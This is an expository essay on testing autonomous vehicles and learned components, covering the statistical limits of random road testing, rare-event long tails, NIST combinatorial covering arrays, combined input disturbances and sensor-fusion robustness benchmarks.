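Random testing of driverless cars becomes impractical because the failures that matter must be extremely rare. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) instead argues that random testing cannot provide sufficient evidence, even over a very large number of simulated miles, because a car faces a vast and perhaps infinite number of scenarios. That conclusion does not follow from the number of scenarios. If a car could meet infinitely many situations and crashed on one trip in ten, 29 random trips would include at least one crash with 95% probability. The paper makes a stronger objection when it says that simulated miles are worth little unless developers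 can explain how they correspond to real driving.

The bound covers only the average over all trips. Suppose the robot hits every wheelchair user it meets, but meets one on only one trip in 10,000. It would probably pass the test of 2,995 trips, and the claim of fewer than one collision in 1,000 trips would still be true.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, distinguish the curse of dimensionality from the curse of rarity. The first is the exponential growth that made the delivery robot's input histories so numerous. The second arises when important events are so rare that almost all the data contain little information about them, regardless of the number of variables.

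A simple machine can be hard to test just because its failures are rare. An anti-lock brake has only one input in its simplified form, but by the zero-failure bound, confirming a failure rate of one in a billion stops takes 3 billion failure-free stops.

The rarity of critical moments makes a network harder to train as well as to test. If one moment of driving in a million is critical, the ordinary moments add noise to the estimates that guide training. Under a simplifying assumption, Liu and Feng calculate that this noise can make the variance of the estimates a million times larger.

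High dimensionality and rarity each obstruct the usual remedy for the other. Deep learning works well with many variables but needs plenty of relevant examples, which are scarce when the events are rare. Engineers can make rare events more frequent in simulation and then correct the resulting estimate, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables. According to Liu and Feng, most such methods therefore handle only short stretches of driving with few other road users.

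### How inputs and autonomy make the sample less trustworthy

More inputs and more autonomy make the conditions behind the formula harder to meet. The first condition is that the testers know the operational profile. If a system reacts to one temperature reading, they need to know how often each temperature occurs, but if it reacts to ice, crowds, glare and a dispatcher's instructions, they need to know how often each combination of these occurs.

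Suppose the robot collides on one icy trip in 100 and never on other trips, and that a tenth of its trips in use are icy. Its true collision rate is one in 1,000, so it should not pass. But if only one test trip in 100 is icy, the robot has a 74% chance of completing all 2,995 test trips without a collision, instead of the 5% given by the bound, whether or not the tester knows that ice matters.

Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, developed a Bayesian method for scheduling tests. They assume that testing covers the operational design domain evenly, but acknowledge that some parts of the domain are harder to test and that favouring certain scenarios may lead to wrong conclusions. Developers may also have reason to prefer miles that are easy to drive. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal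 Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a company that accumulates mileage on empty roads.

Counting trials is harder for a system that acts continuously. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour of crossing a quiet park, but these amount to far fewer than 36,000 independent trials. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) treat a safety monitor's successive decisions as independent in their calculations and acknowledge that this is at best an approximation.

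Autonomy makes the profile of situations a system meets depend on the system's own behaviour. A car that leaves large gaps gives other drivers room to cut in, so it meets more sudden cut-ins than one that follows closely on the same road. Recordings of one car's drives therefore do not show what another would have met. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argue that this prevents developers from validating a car's planning on recorded data alone. Similarly, a simulator that predicts accidents accurately for the current software may not do so for the next version, if that version sometimes makes odd moves that confuse human drivers but get no reaction from the simulated ones.

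A system's actions can make it hard to tell whether it was right. Salako and Muhammad describe a monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, the log does not show whether braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not braked, and the result depends on how they model the other road users.

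### What a software change does to the evidence

All these calculations apply to one version of the software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one death in a billion hours of driving, and estimate that testing a car against it would take about 30 billion miles. They argue that if a developer then changed one line of the planning code, the testing would have to start again, because nobody could know whether the change had introduced a new failure.

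Miles driven by an old software version still count as evidence for a new one if there is good reason to think the new version is no worse, as when the only change is a corrected spelling mistake in a menu. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much they count, using the example of an old version that had driven the 69 million failure-free miles its assessor required. If the assessor were certain that the new version was at least as safe, it would need no test miles of its own. If she were 99% confident, it would need about 19 million, and if she were 80% confident, about 170 million.

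The last figure is more than twice what the original version needed because the assessor has replaced a strong belief, that the car is probably 100 times safer than human drivers, with a weaker one, that the new version is probably no worse than the old. Zhao and colleagues do not recommend discarding the old evidence, though they see some use in comparing results with and without it.

Whether the doubt is closer to 1% or 20% depends partly on the system's complexity. An engineer can trace how a new threshold affects an anti-lock brake. But retraining a network that combines seven sensors may change any of its responses, so 99% confidence is difficult to defend. Adding a sensor can have the same effect. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every software update, perhaps weekly, potentially invalidates earlier experience, as does every change in the cars' operating environment.

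### Rare events that testing never shows

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that unusual situations limit what road testing can achieve. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), he and Michael Wagner imagine a developer who has collected 100 million miles of road data, used it in 10 billion miles of simulation and checked the simulator with 10 million miles of road tests. They point out that many events that occur once in 100 million miles will be missing from the data. Each kind is rare, but there may be so many kinds that cars in service encounter one fairly often.

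Ordinary things combine to create many kinds of rare situations. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* mentions a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflected red lights. A robotaxi will encounter plenty of children, raincoats and red lights separately, but it may seldom encounter them together.

Whether developers can remove failures depends on how the failures are distributed among faults. Two cars might each fail ten times per 100 million miles. The first has ten faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million miles. A test of that length will reveal about six of them on average, and repairing those removes more than 60% of the risk. The second car has 1,000 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 10 billion miles. The same test will reveal about ten, and repairing them removes only 1% of the risk. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018)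 warns that driving, failing and fixing could fail as a development method if faults are distributed like the second car's. A forum post, *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, attributes the difficulty to high-dimensional spaces, which have exponentially many corners, and a patch for one corner does not repair the others.

Testers can still measure the second car's overall failure rate, because that car fails about ten times in the test, as the first car does. They can bound a risk without listing the events that cause it, because the zero-failure bound covers every failure on a representative mile, including those nobody imagined. If a car drives 275 million such miles without a death, the bound covers all the unseen kinds of fatal event combined. Koopman and Wagner's developer has driven only 10 million miles of road tests, far too few to support a claim about events that occur once in 100 million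 miles.

The severity of an event can also be bounded. A reply to the forum post considers an insurer whose worst possible loss is 10 billion dollars. If that loss happened once in a million months, it would add 10,000 dollars to the expected monthly cost, which the insurer could include in its premiums without knowing what might cause the loss. The argument works for a delivery robot, which can harm only the people near it. It is less reassuring when one failure could kill thousands, since even a very small probability would be too high.

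Developers can also combine a list of known situations with a bound on everything else:

total risk ≤ (sum over listed situations of frequency × chance of failure) + (frequency of unlisted situations × highest chance of failure in them).

In this form, a car that copes safely with unfamiliar situations needs fewer test miles. If the car might kill someone in every unlisted situation, its developers need 275 million miles without encountering such a situation to bring the last term down to the human death rate. If it stops safely in 99% of them, they need only about 2.75 million miles without encountering one. But they must then demonstrate the 99%, which takes about 300 unfamiliar situations without a failure, and the situations tested must be representative of those nobody has listed.

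Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, modelled testing on listed situations and testing by accumulating miles, and found that neither gives better evidence in all conditions.

Koopman and Wagner accept that developers will have to release cars before the evidence is conclusive. They propose that developers test as much as is practicable, show that the expected risk is acceptable, and then use data from cars in service to reduce the uncertainty. Near misses matter to this plan because they may be common enough to reveal a problem before anyone dies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that the relation between near misses and accidents holds in rare, difficult cases. If they are right, a car with few near misses could still fail badly without earlier warning in such a case.

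## Failure records and the testing of input combinations

Testers would need to run far fewer than the delivery robot's 15,625 input combinations if each of its faults depended on only one or two inputs. Suppose the robot brakes late whenever the light is dim and the battery is cold. Any test that combines those two values can expose the fault, whatever the values of the other four inputs. This is an interaction fault, one that appears only when two or more inputs take particular values together.

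In 1999, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began examining failure records to find out how many factors must combine to trigger real faults, which testers cannot learn from counting input combinations alone. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, nobody had previously studied how often failures depend on more than two factors.

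### What the failure records show

The earliest records concerned medical devices. *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* (Wallace and Kuhn, 2001) examined 15 years of recalls over software failures that had caused no death or injury. Only 109 of the 342 recalls gave enough detail to show what triggered the failure. *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (Kuhn and Reilly, 2002) then examined 194 bug reports for the Mozilla web browser and 171 for the Apache web server. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) added 329 error reports from a large NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data.

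For each failure, the researchers counted the conditions needed to reproduce it. If a microwave oven's controller fails when the power is set to high and the timer to 20 minutes, the count is two. One browser report described a window that stayed blank until the user typed a search term. Opening the window reproduced the fault, so the count was one.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) combined these results with another researcher's figures for network security software. The table gives the percentage of failures that could be triggered by the stated number of factors or fewer.

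| Factors | Medical devices | Browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei call this pattern the interaction rule. One factor or two together cause most failures, and larger combinations cause progressively fewer. None of the failures required more than six factors, and NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, updated in 2025, reports no later failure that did.

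The share of single-factor failures ranges from 17% to 68%, so it matters how many factors testers combine. Many testers cover only pairs of values, which by these figures would have exposed 97% of the medical device failures but only 62% of the network security failures. Kuhn (2024), in *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?*, attributes such differences to use, because as more people test and run a program, they find the single-factor faults and the harder ones remain. The medical devices do not fit this explanation. They were already on sale, yet nearly all their failures needed only one or two factors. Kuhn and Reilly suggest that the devices' software may have been smaller and less complex.

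Kuhn and Reilly also mention NASA's Remote Agent, an early autonomous system that planned a spacecraft's operations without human intervention. Tests of all pairs of inputs found 88% of the bugs that affected whether it reached a workable plan, but only 50% of those in the interface to its engine. The NASA team did not test combinations of more than two inputs, so it is unclear how many inputs had to combine to trigger the missed bugs.

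NIST's own studies cover about 800 failure records, and none of the failures needed more than six factors. If these were a random sample of all failures in such software, the zero-failure bound would put the share that need seven or more factors below about 0.4%. But the sample is not random, because it includes only failures that somebody noticed, diagnosed and wrote down. A fault that needs seven particular values, each of which occurs independently in one run in ten, causes about one failure in ten million runs and may never reach a bug database. Kuhn and Reilly acknowledge that testers may have been finding the easier bugs.

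The counts are also uncertain. Some server reports listed every configuration setting, although perhaps only one or two mattered, which would make the count too high. In other reports, a single function call may have set several conditions at once, which would make the count too low.

### Covering every small combination

If each fault can be triggered by a combination of t or fewer factors, a tester can trigger them all with a covering array, a set of tests that contains every combination of values for any t factors.

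A small set of tests that covers all pairs of values is easy to build by hand. For example, three of the robot's inputs might have two values each: the light is good or dim, the battery is charged or low, and the dispatcher's instruction is to continue or to return. There are eight combinations, but four are enough to cover all pairs. Each test uses a different combination of light and battery, and the instruction is "return" if the light is dim or the battery is low, but not both, and "continue" otherwise.

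| Test | Light | Battery | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | charged | continue |
| 2 | good | low | return |
| 3 | dim | charged | return |
| 4 | dim | low | continue |

Any two columns now contain all four pairs of values, so these four tests can trigger every fault that depends on one or two factors. They can miss a fault that depends on three. If the robot fails only when the light is dim, the battery is low and the instruction is to return, all four tests will pass.

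A fourth on-off input requires a fifth test, but six tests are enough for as many as ten inputs. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give the exact rule. N tests can cover all pairs of values for k on-off inputs as long as

k ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. By this rule, eight tests are enough for 35 inputs.

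Kuhn, Kacker and Lei illustrate three-way testing with a word processor that has ten text options, such as bold and underline, each on or off. Exhaustive testing takes 2^10, or 1,024, tests. There are 120 ways to choose three options, each with eight possible settings, which makes 960 three-way combinations. Every test covers 120 of these, and 13 well-chosen tests cover them all. But sets this small can be hard to find, and NIST's generator uses 20 tests for a problem of this size.

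The same reasoning applies to k factors with v values each. They have C(k, t) × v^t combinations of t values, and each test contains C(k, t) of them, so no array can have fewer than v^t tests. Some overlap between tests is usually unavoidable, and the size of the array grows roughly with

v^t × log k.

Exhaustive testing of k inputs with v values each takes v^k tests. The size of a covering array grows only with the logarithm of k, so each extra input adds few tests. The robot's six channels, with five values each, need only 25 tests for all pairs and 125 for all triples. A rain sensor would multiply the exhaustive count by five but add only a few tests to the array for pairs. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei give the example of a control panel with 34 switches, which has 17 billion settings. An array of 33 tests covers every three-way combination, and 85 tests cover every four-way combination.

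The number of tests needed rises steeply as t increases. For a device with 20 inputs and ten values for each, 180 tests can cover all pairs, but Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo estimate that four-way coverage takes about 20,000. Six-way coverage would take at least a million. The robot has only six channels, so six-way coverage of a single decision means testing all 15,625 cases. Relying on the limit of six may therefore save no tests on a small system and require too many to run on a large one. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei advise starting with pairs and increasing t until the tests stop finding faults, then perhaps increasing it by one more.

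In some cases, random tests cover nearly as many combinations as a covering array. For ten on-off inputs, 20 random tests cover about 92% of the three-way combinations, though covering the rest took 61 tests in NIST's trial. For 20 inputs with six values each, a random set as large as the covering array covers 97%. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei report conflicting results from studies of which method finds more faults. The clearest advantage of a covering array is that it leaves no combination out.

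### Constraints and the order of events

Some combinations of inputs cannot occur. In another example from *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, an application must run on different combinations of operating system, browser, internet protocol, processor and database. Ten tests cover all pairs, but two of them put Internet Explorer on an operating system that cannot run it. Deleting these two would also remove the only test of Linux with the newer internet protocol. If the tester instead gives the test generator the constraint in advance, it produces nine valid tests that cover every pair that can occur.

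Constraints make the smallest array harder to find. Serra and colleagues point out that finding the smallest array that covers all pairs of on-off inputs is easy, but becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, which means that no known method always finds it efficiently. A constraint can also exclude inputs that matter, such as the impossible readings of a broken temperature sensor.

Other faults depend on the order of events. A failure might occur when an operator connects device A, but only if device B is already connected. NIST addresses these faults with a sequence covering array, a set of tests that together contain every ordering of any t events, with other events allowed in between. Two tests are enough for pairs, because the tester can list the events in any order and then reverse the list. Ten devices can be connected in 3,628,800 orders, but 14 tests cover every ordering of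 any three devices.

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe how testers used this method on a system in which an operator starts a laptop, opens an application, runs a scan and connects five peripherals. These eight steps have 40,320 possible orders, of which about 7,000 are valid and meaningfully different. Each test required somebody to plug in equipment by hand, and the testers settled on 19 tests.

Such arrays treat each event as happening once and ignore the time between events, whereas the robot receives new readings at every decision. A tester could instead treat each reading at each decision as a separate factor, so three decisions would give 18 factors with five values each. Judging by NIST's figures for similar sizes, a few hundred tests would cover all triples, compared with 3.8 trillion possible histories. But the tester would have to set every reading independently, and on a real pavement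 the robot's first move affects what it senses next. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warn that combination testing may be less effective for real-time software and other programs that depend on sequences of events.

### Measuring the coverage of existing tests

Many organisations already have large collections of tests that nobody designed as covering arrays. They can still measure how many combinations those tests include:

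t-way coverage = (t-way value combinations in at least one test) ÷ (all valid t-way value combinations).

Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues (2013), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, demonstrate this with four on-off variables (a, b, c and d) and four tests (0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111).

| Variables | Values covered | Values missing |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 00, 01, 10 | 11 |
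| a and c | 00, 01, 10 | 11 |
| a and d | 00, 01, 11 | 10 |
| b and c | 00, 11 | 01, 10 |
| b and d | 00, 01, 10, 11 | none |
| c and d | 00, 01, 10, 11 | none |

Six pairs of variables with four pairs of values each make 24 combinations, and the tests contain 19 of them, or 79%. The table also shows the five missing combinations, which two more tests, 1100 and 1010, would cover.

The researchers developed this measure to examine tests of spacecraft software. One system had 82 variables, of which 75 were on-off and none had more than six values. These allow about 20 trillion trillion input combinations. Engineers wrote 7,489 tests to check normal operation, performance and the response to various faults. They relied on their own judgement and did not aim for any level of combinatorial coverage. NIST reports that the tests covered 94.0% of two-way combinations, 83.1% of three-way, 66.8% of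 four-way and 53.6% of five-way.

The 82 variables have about 14,800 pairs of values, so the 6% gap for pairs means that nearly 900 had never occurred in a test. A covering array for pairs would need at least 36 tests, because two of the variables have six values each, but probably not many more. A few dozen tests could therefore have covered every pair, including those that thousands of tests had missed. The figures do not show whether any of the untested pairs would have caused a failure.

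Other test collections have much larger gaps. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) cites an analysis of tests that engineers at Bombardier Transportation wrote by hand. On average, these tests covered 78.6% of two-way combinations, 57% of three-way and 13% of six-way.

### What the tester still has to supply

A covering array contains only the factors and values that the tester has chosen. If she does not think of rain, the array will omit it whatever the value of t. She must also divide continuous readings into bands, and Kuhn, Kacker and Lei recommend no more than eight to ten values per factor to keep the number of tests manageable. Since tests can still miss a fault within a band, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo call the method "pseudoexhaustive" at best for most real systems.

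Every test also needs an oracle. The simplest approach is to run the array and look for crashes or other obvious failures. Programmers can also write assertions, or conditions that must always hold, into the code and count any violation as a failure. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei report that tests of smart cards found 80% to 90% of errors this way. An oracle is harder to provide for a driverless car, because a covering array includes, by design, odd combinations for which nobody may have decided what the car should do.

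Passing every test in a covering array also does not support a claim about how often the system will fail, because the array covers rare and common input combinations about equally rather than in proportion to how often they occur in operation.

### Why a learned component may not follow the rule

The failure records come from conventional software. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that failures in such software may need few factors because most branches in the code depend on few variables. For example, if a program reaches a faulty line only when the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300, the fault involves two factors. They examined 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software and found that 74% involved a single variable and 98% involved three or fewer. Only 19 involved more than six.

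A neural network has no written branches of this kind between an image and its answer. A very simple detector might multiply the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, add up the results and report a pedestrian if the total exceeds a threshold. If the weights are similar in size, any six pixels contribute less than a thousandth of the largest possible total. Fixing their values hardly affects the answer, so an error will usually depend on thousands of pixels together. Real networks are far more complicated but also combine many small contributions.

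Covering arrays would be useless at the pixel level even if six pixels were enough to cause a failure. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, six-way coverage would take at least 256^6 (about 280 trillion) images, nearly all of which would look like noise rather than a street.

However, the number of factors depends on how the tester describes the input. The steering network turned towards a guard rail when the image became slightly darker. This changed thousands of factors if each pixel counts as one, but only the lighting if the factors describe the scene. Testers can therefore choose factors such as light, weather and road type, and NIST lists research that takes such factors from a system's operating conditions.

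This makes the count manageable but weakens the guarantee. A written rule that depends only on light and weather treats all scenes with the same light and weather alike, but a neural network may recognise one cyclist at dusk in the rain and miss the next. Testing each combination once may therefore not be enough.

NIST's researchers argue for measuring input coverage because the established alternative, measuring code coverage, reveals little about a neural network. For example, US aviation regulators require tests of the most critical software to show that every condition in a decision can independently affect its outcome. Kuhn considers neuron coverage only an indirect measure, with an unclear relation to accuracy. He proposes measuring which combinations of conditions the training and test data contain, and looking for problems among the missing ones. NIST's *Autonomous Systems Assurance*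 (2016) likewise says that assurance requires evidence that the test environment covers the conditions a system may meet.

Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker give the example of a vehicle simulation that includes snow under cloudy skies and dry roads in sunshine, but never snow in sunshine. Each condition appears somewhere in the data, so a checklist of single conditions would miss the gap, while a check of pairs of conditions would find it.

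This argument assumes only that a system is less trustworthy in combinations of conditions it has never encountered, which is a weaker assumption than that the interaction rule holds for neural networks. Kuhn notes that some accidents have involved three or four conditions at once. Researchers have begun comparing image collections to test whether missing combinations predict errors, but Kuhn says much more work is needed to establish that link.

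## Experiments that add or combine inputs

A lane detector may work in fog or with motion blur but fail when both occur together. If testers could calculate its accuracy under both conditions from its accuracy under each, they would not need to test the combination. NIST's failure records don't show whether such a calculation would work for learned components, because the records come from conventional software. Researchers have therefore run experiments on learned components, some combining disturbances and others removing or corrupting whole sensors.

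### Predicting combined disturbances

*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) tests five networks, one each for reading handwritten digits, classifying small photographs, detecting objects in urban driving scenes, recognising German traffic signs, and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The inputs are disturbed at five levels of severity, with changes such as blur or brightness for images and typing errors for questions. Each test applies one setting of the disturbances to the examples in a data set and records the share that the network still gets right.

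Three disturbances, each absent or at one of five levels, give 216 tests. One has no disturbance, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three.

The simplest way to predict a network's accuracy under combined disturbances is to multiply its accuracies under each one. If a network gets 90% of images right with altered contrast, 80% with altered scale and 70% with blur, and the effects are independent, it should get 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, right with all three. This works only for a network that makes almost no errors on undisturbed images. The object detector's accuracy on those is 82.2%, so multiplying would predict 68% accuracy under two disturbances that have no effect.

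Disturbances can also interact, so Arif and colleagues ran every test with one or two disturbances, fitted a random forest (a statistical model that combines many decision trees) to the results, and used it to predict accuracy in the tests with three. Over 90% of the forest's estimates for the 216 tests were within ten percentage points of the measured accuracy, but these include the 91 tests used to train it. A harder check used the 27 tests with all three disturbances at level three or above, none of which were in the training data. The forest's estimate of average accuracy on these was wrong by up to 10.9 percentage points, depending on the network.

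Four disturbances give 1,296 tests, of which only 171 include at most two disturbances. Predictions from those 171 tests were about as accurate as in the smaller experiment, and adding results from some tests with three disturbances improved them. The saving would be much larger with ten disturbances, where only 1,176 of about 60 million tests include at most two, but Arif and colleagues checked predictions for no more than four disturbances.

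Testing inputs in pairs is essential. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) reports that standard neural networks poorly predict the combined effect of several factors when trained on examples with only one factor active at a time. Such examples cannot show whether two factors reinforce each other or cancel out.

These results resemble the interaction rule, since small combinations of inputs again provide most of the information. But a combination only changes a network's error rate, so each test in these experiments requires hundreds or thousands of examples. Predicting the average accurately also doesn't identify which examples fail.

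Severe combinations can also make an image unrecognisable even to a person, in which case the system's error doesn't count as a fault. Arif and colleagues looked for such cases using a statistical measure of image realism. They compared two altered versions of one image, each with severity levels that added up to ten. The version with four disturbances was probably still a valid test, but the version with three probably wasn't. Testers therefore can't count disturbances to decide how far to alter an image, and have to judge which conditions the system could plausibly encounter.

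### Combinations missing from the training data

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) examined which combinations were missing from a network's training data. Their example was a network that decides whether a satellite image contains an aircraft, using 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. A network trained on the larger, southern set lost accuracy on the northern images, but one trained on the smaller, northern set lost none on the southern images. *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* (2021), which used aircraft images from the same two regions, reports that accuracy fell from nearly 98% in the south to nearly 85% in the north.

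More training data usually helps, so Lanus and colleagues looked at the variety of the images. They described each one by 12 features, divided each feature into three bands, and calculated

unseen share = (pairs of values in the new data but not in the training data) ÷ (pairs of values in the new data).

According to Kuhn, 12% of the pairs in the northern images were missing from the southern ones, but only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern ones. The shared pairs therefore make up 98% of the southern total and 88% of the northern total, so the northern set had about a tenth more distinct pairs with half as many images.

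*Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* argues that this measure could have predicted the loss of accuracy. But the evidence is one pair of data sets compared in two directions, and the regions may differ in ways that the 12 features do not record. The study of transfer distance found that, among northern images without aircraft, those the network got wrong were on average less like the southern training images than those it got right. Missing combinations could explain this, but so could many other differences between the regions.

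Later work has made the link between coverage and accuracy look weaker. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a combination may need to appear many times in the training data before it influences a learned model, but the unseen share is the same whether it appears once or a thousand times. They trained several classical machine-learning algorithms on one public data set, varying how unevenly the training data covered combinations. Uneven coverage sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Measures of feature importance did not predict the effect, and adding data did not always remove it.

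The choice of features also affects how well the measure predicts errors. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) reports that it predicts them better after metric learning, a technique that rearranges data so that similar examples lie close together. Testers can reasonably use a list of missing combinations to decide where to look for errors, but not yet to predict how many there will be.

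### Removing, corrupting and misaligning sensors

Unlike these experiments, research on sensor fusion adds input channels. An added channel could be a second sensor or, for a software agent, a new tool. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) tested a network that turns camera images and lidar returns into two overhead maps and then merges them. They used recorded drives through Boston and Singapore. They blurred parts of the camera images to imitate a dirty or fogged lens, and deleted lidar points at random to imitate bad weather. The table gives mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rises as the network finds more objects and falls as it makes more false detections.

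| Sensors in use | Clean data | Camera obscured | Lidar degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 35.6 | 20.9 | – |
| Lidar only | 64.7 | – | 34.1 |
| Both | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.1 |

Adding the camera raised the score by only 3.8 points when the lidar was clean, but by much more when the lidar was degraded. Adding an obscured camera to clean lidar still raised the score slightly. In every condition in this experiment, the combination scored higher than the better single sensor.

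*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes a recurring failure in networks that label every part of a three-dimensional scene, in which combining a corrupted sensor with a sound one can give worse results than using the sound one alone. Sensor failures and drifting calibration lowered the scores of leading methods by 5 to 16 points. The paper's method estimates how reliable the camera's information is and gives that information less weight when it is poor. Under sensor failures, this method lost 1.2 points, compared with about 5 for a strong rival.

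*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six camera-lidar detectors against 16 kinds of corruption at three levels of severity, including failures of both sensors at once. Losing some of the camera views or part of the lidar returns had little effect on accuracy, but losing both together reduced it substantially. A tester who tried these two failures only separately would have missed the interaction and judged the detectors robust.

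Some failures can occur only in a system with more than one sensor, so testing each sensor by itself cannot reveal them. For example, a camera and a lidar may both work perfectly while a knocked bracket leaves one of them pointing a few degrees off its calibrated direction. Their clocks may also drift apart, so that the network merges a current image with an old scan. Liu and colleagues simulated the first problem with rotations of one to three degrees and the second with frozen frames. They list misalignment among the corruptions that do significant damage.

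Their results also bear on the claim by Sparrow and colleagues that testers cannot infer how an autonomous system behaves between the points they have tested. For most corruptions, the detectors' accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as severity increased, which would make such inferences reasonable. In fog, however, accuracy held steady at visibilities of 300 and 150 metres, then dropped sharply at 50 metres. Timing errors produced a similar drop at the highest severity level. Three levels are too few to show where the drop begins, and the results are averages over many scenes, so accuracy may change less smoothly in individual scenes.

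Researchers often report robustness as the share of its clean accuracy that a network keeps on corrupted data, which can mislead. Liu and colleagues also tested four networks that build road maps. The one with the highest clean score, 74.3, kept the smallest share on average, 50.3%, while the one with the lowest clean score, 62.5, kept the largest, 55.9%. But these shares amount to average scores of about 37 and 35, so the network that kept the smallest share was still the more accurate of the two on corrupted data. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) warns that the ratio can improve merely because a network has become worse on clean data. Among the detectors, however, the one with the highest clean score did do worse under corruption, averaging about 46, compared with 49 for a rival with a slightly lower clean score.

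Developers can prepare a network for a missing sensor by withholding one at random during training. *MambaFusion* (2026) used this technique and kept 85% of its mean average precision when the camera failed completely, but only 67% when the lidar did. The paper says the remaining performance preserves "essential safety margins", but a detection score cannot establish that a car could drive safely after losing a third of its accuracy.

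A system trained to handle sensor failures still has to be tested on them. Paek and Kong (2025), in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, trained a network on all seven combinations of working camera, lidar and radar. With k sensors there are 2^k − 1 such combinations, so ten sensors would have 1,023. If a vehicle is meant to keep driving after any loss, its testers have to consider them all. Paek and Kong also note that in the common design, which combines the sensors' data early and closely, changing the number of sensors requires retraining the whole network, which weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

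The network in *Resilient Sensor Fusion* assigns each candidate object to a part that uses the camera, the lidar or both. With clean data, 94% of candidates went to the part that uses both. When the camera failed, all of them went to the lidar part. When the lidar failed, 92% went to the camera part, but the other 8% still went to the part that uses both. This assignment adds a decision that can go wrong, but logging it would help a tester tell a bad choice of sensor from bad detection.

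Researchers tested all these networks on failures they had thought of in advance. *SARFusion* (2026) criticises much of the work on robust fusion for focusing on predefined corruptions and the loss of whole sensors. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) leaves to future work the cases where several types of corruption affect the sensors at once. This is a considerable gap, because a wet, dirty and slightly misaligned camera is common on winter roads.

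### Coverage of neurons and of situations

Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate, was the first coverage measure designed for neural networks. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao et al., 2025) reviews 89 papers on it and its successors. Some newer measures divide each neuron's range of outputs in training into sections, then count how many sections the tests reach. Another, surprise coverage, compares each test's pattern of neuron outputs with the patterns from training. A test set scores well if its inputs range from familiar to very unfamiliar.

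The evidence that these measures reveal faults is weak. One early study in the review found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and errors on natural inputs. Test sets with high coverage had found many errors mainly because they included generated adversarial inputs. A later study kept the number of tests constant and varied the proportion of adversarial examples. Surprise coverage rose with the number of errors, but measures based on neuron outputs did not. The number of input categories in the tests affected neuron coverage but had little effect on surprise coverage. The results of Ren and colleagues on transformers are consistent with these findings.

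Guo and colleagues also report that retraining a network on inputs that raise coverage does not necessarily make it more robust. In two of the comparisons they review, the network's own uncertainty, a simpler measure than coverage, worked better for choosing which inputs to examine or retrain on, but surprise coverage did better in a third.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, objects to coverage measures of any kind because they ignore how often each situation occurs. Suppose a network recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will report 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will report 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy in use there would be about 90.7%. Both testers could have found this figure by weighting their results:

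accuracy in use = sum over classes of (frequency of the class × accuracy within it).

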